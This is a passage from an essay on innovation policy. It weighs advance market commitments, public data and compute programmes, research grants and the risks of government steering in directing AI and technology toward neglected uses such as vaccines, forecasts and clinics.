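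In 2009 five governments and the Gates Foundation made such a promise, worth $1.5 billion, for vaccines against pneumococcus, a bacterium that causes pneumonia and meningitis. Companies received extra money for their early doses if they agreed to keep supplying doses for years at no more than $3.50 each. *Advance Market Commitments* (Kremer, Levin and Snyder, 2020) reports that more than 150 million children received the vaccines, which saved an estimated 700,000 lives.

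The vaccines clearly worked, but people dispute how much of the benefit came from the commitment. Pfizer and GSK had developed theirs for rich countries, and both were on the market or close to it when the commitment began. Médecins Sans Frontières, the medical charity, argued that the commitment overpaid two very profitable companies. Kremer and colleagues reply that for a vaccine so close to completion, the aim was to get factories built. They compare its rollout with that of the rotavirus vaccine, which had no such commitment and took about five years longer to reach the same relative coverage in poor countries.

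That comparison is fairly good evidence that the money sped up delivery, though it involves only two vaccines, and Kremer helped invent the idea of such commitments. The evidence that the scheme led to new products is weaker. A cheaper vaccine from the Serum Institute of India arrived about ten years later, but its developers had also received grants.

A commitment to buy better forecasts suits the monsoon in one respect, because anyone can check a forecast against the rain that falls. The sponsor could pay for each day by which a forecast is more accurate than what farmers already expect. But Google and the European weather centre already give away good global models, so the commitment might pay for improvements that will appear anyway. India lacks evidence on harvests, and Africa lacks local measurements. Paying for accuracy at newly installed rain gauges would be more useful.

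Good software for reading tuberculosis X-rays already exists, so the best target for further effort is probably the confirming test. At Uganda's costs, halving the test's price would cut the total cost per positive result by 18%. Paying companies for each X-ray their software reads would be a mistake, because they would earn most by screening healthy people.

A payment per dose also fails for antibiotics that doctors should keep in reserve. Since 2022 England's health service has instead paid a fixed yearly fee for two antibiotics, no matter how little doctors use them. This rewards a company for making a drug available without rewarding overuse. But both drugs were already on sale, so there is not yet evidence that the scheme can bring a new one to market.

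Every such promise depends on the standard the product must meet. If the sponsor sets it too low, companies will make something that passes but that few people want, and if it is too high, nobody will try. Companies must also believe that the sponsor will still pay in ten years, so the money has to be legally committed from the start.

### Supplying data, computing and research money

Public data can be the most valuable thing a government provides, as the Protein Data Bank was for AlphaFold. Williams (2013), in *Intellectual Property Rights and Innovation*, measured the value of openness by studying genes that the company Celera sequenced before the public Human Genome Project did. Celera temporarily restricted the use of these genes, and they later attracted 20–30% less research and product development than comparable genes that had been public from the start.

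Several new programmes supply data and computing for AI. President Trump launched the Genesis Mission in November 2025. Under it, the US Department of Energy is to connect its supercomputers, scientific data and automated laboratories in one platform for AI research, with the goal of doubling the productivity of American science within a decade. The department announced more than $320 million of funding in December 2025. France, several foundations and companies including Google launched a partnership called Current AI in Paris in February 2025. It began with $400 million in commitments, which the partners hope to increase to $2.5 billion in five years. Current AI supports tools that serve the public and open data, which could include speech recordings in neglected languages.

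Together, these initial sums equal what Meta spent on data centres and other lasting assets in about two days of the third quarter of 2026. Small sums can still be useful, since a good dataset can be cheap. But both programmes are too new for anyone to have measured their effect on scientific discoveries or public services. The White House gave the Department of Energy 270 days to demonstrate a first version of the platform on at least one scientific problem. A demonstration would show that the platform runs, but it wouldn't show whether scientists become more productive by using it. The department could test that by holding a lottery for some of the computing time and comparing the productivity of winners and losers.

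More computing will help only where computing is scarce. Many scientists already have more hypotheses than they can test, so the Genesis Mission's automated laboratories may be more valuable than its computing. A platform run by the Department of Energy will also do little for a clinic in Malawi.

The evidence on ordinary research grants is better. Azoulay and colleagues (2019) estimated that each extra $10 million of US government funding for medical research led to 2.7 more patents by private companies. Howell (2017) compared small companies that narrowly won or lost Department of Energy grants, and found that an early grant roughly doubled a company's chance of later attracting venture capital, while larger grants at a later stage had much less effect.

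However, Myers (2020), in *The Elasticity of Science*, found that when the government offered medical researchers funding for particular topics, it took a lot of money to move them even slightly from their usual subjects. Funders may therefore get more from training new researchers in neglected subjects than from trying to attract established ones.

### The case against steering

Governments have sometimes chosen the wrong technology. In 1982 Japan began a ten-year project, costing about $400 million, to build a new generation of computers for AI. Its planners bet on logical rules and specialised machines. Ordinary computers improved so fast that hardly anyone wanted the specialised ones, and the AI methods that later succeeded learned from data. In 2009 the US government guaranteed a $535 million loan to Solyndra, a solar panel company that went bankrupt two years later.

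Such stories can't show how well governments choose on average. The Department of Energy, which backed Solyndra, also lent Tesla $465 million under a separate programme, and Tesla repaid it early. The estimates by Azoulay and Howell are more informative because they cover many grants, and they suggest that public research money often produces results. They don't show that officials are good at picking winning technologies, since scientists proposed most of the projects and expert reviewers chose among them.

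The remedies differ in what officials need to know. To design an advertising tax, they need to know that advertising does harm and roughly how much. For an advance market commitment, they need to know what result is worth buying, but not which method will achieve it. Japan's project required officials to know which kind of computer would succeed. The case against steering is strongest where officials have to choose the method, and weakest for basic data that people can use with any method.

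Another objection is that general-purpose models will spread to neglected uses without help. More than a billion people already use ChatGPT each week, many of them for free and some in countries with few doctors or tutors. Penda's clinics use a model that OpenAI built for general use, and India's monsoon forecasts relied partly on a model from Google. A funder who paid for a specialized medical language model in 2022 would probably have wasted the money.

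The same cases also show the limits of this argument. Penda needed staff to fit the model into patient visits, and the Gates Foundation paid for the independent trial. Students in Tennessee seldom used the AI tutor available to them. No study has compared similar clinics or schools with and without outside support over several years to find out how far the models spread on their own.

A funder can ask how soon a company would do the work anyway. Suppose, for illustration, that a speech tool for a neglected language costs $10 million and produces $5 million of benefits a year. If a company would release an equally good tool a year later, funding one now gains only $5 million of benefits, so the funder should wait. If no company would release one for ten years, the same money gains $50 million. The delay is hard to predict when models improve every few months. Paying for recordings of the language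 is safer than paying for the tool, because developers will still need them for next year's better model.
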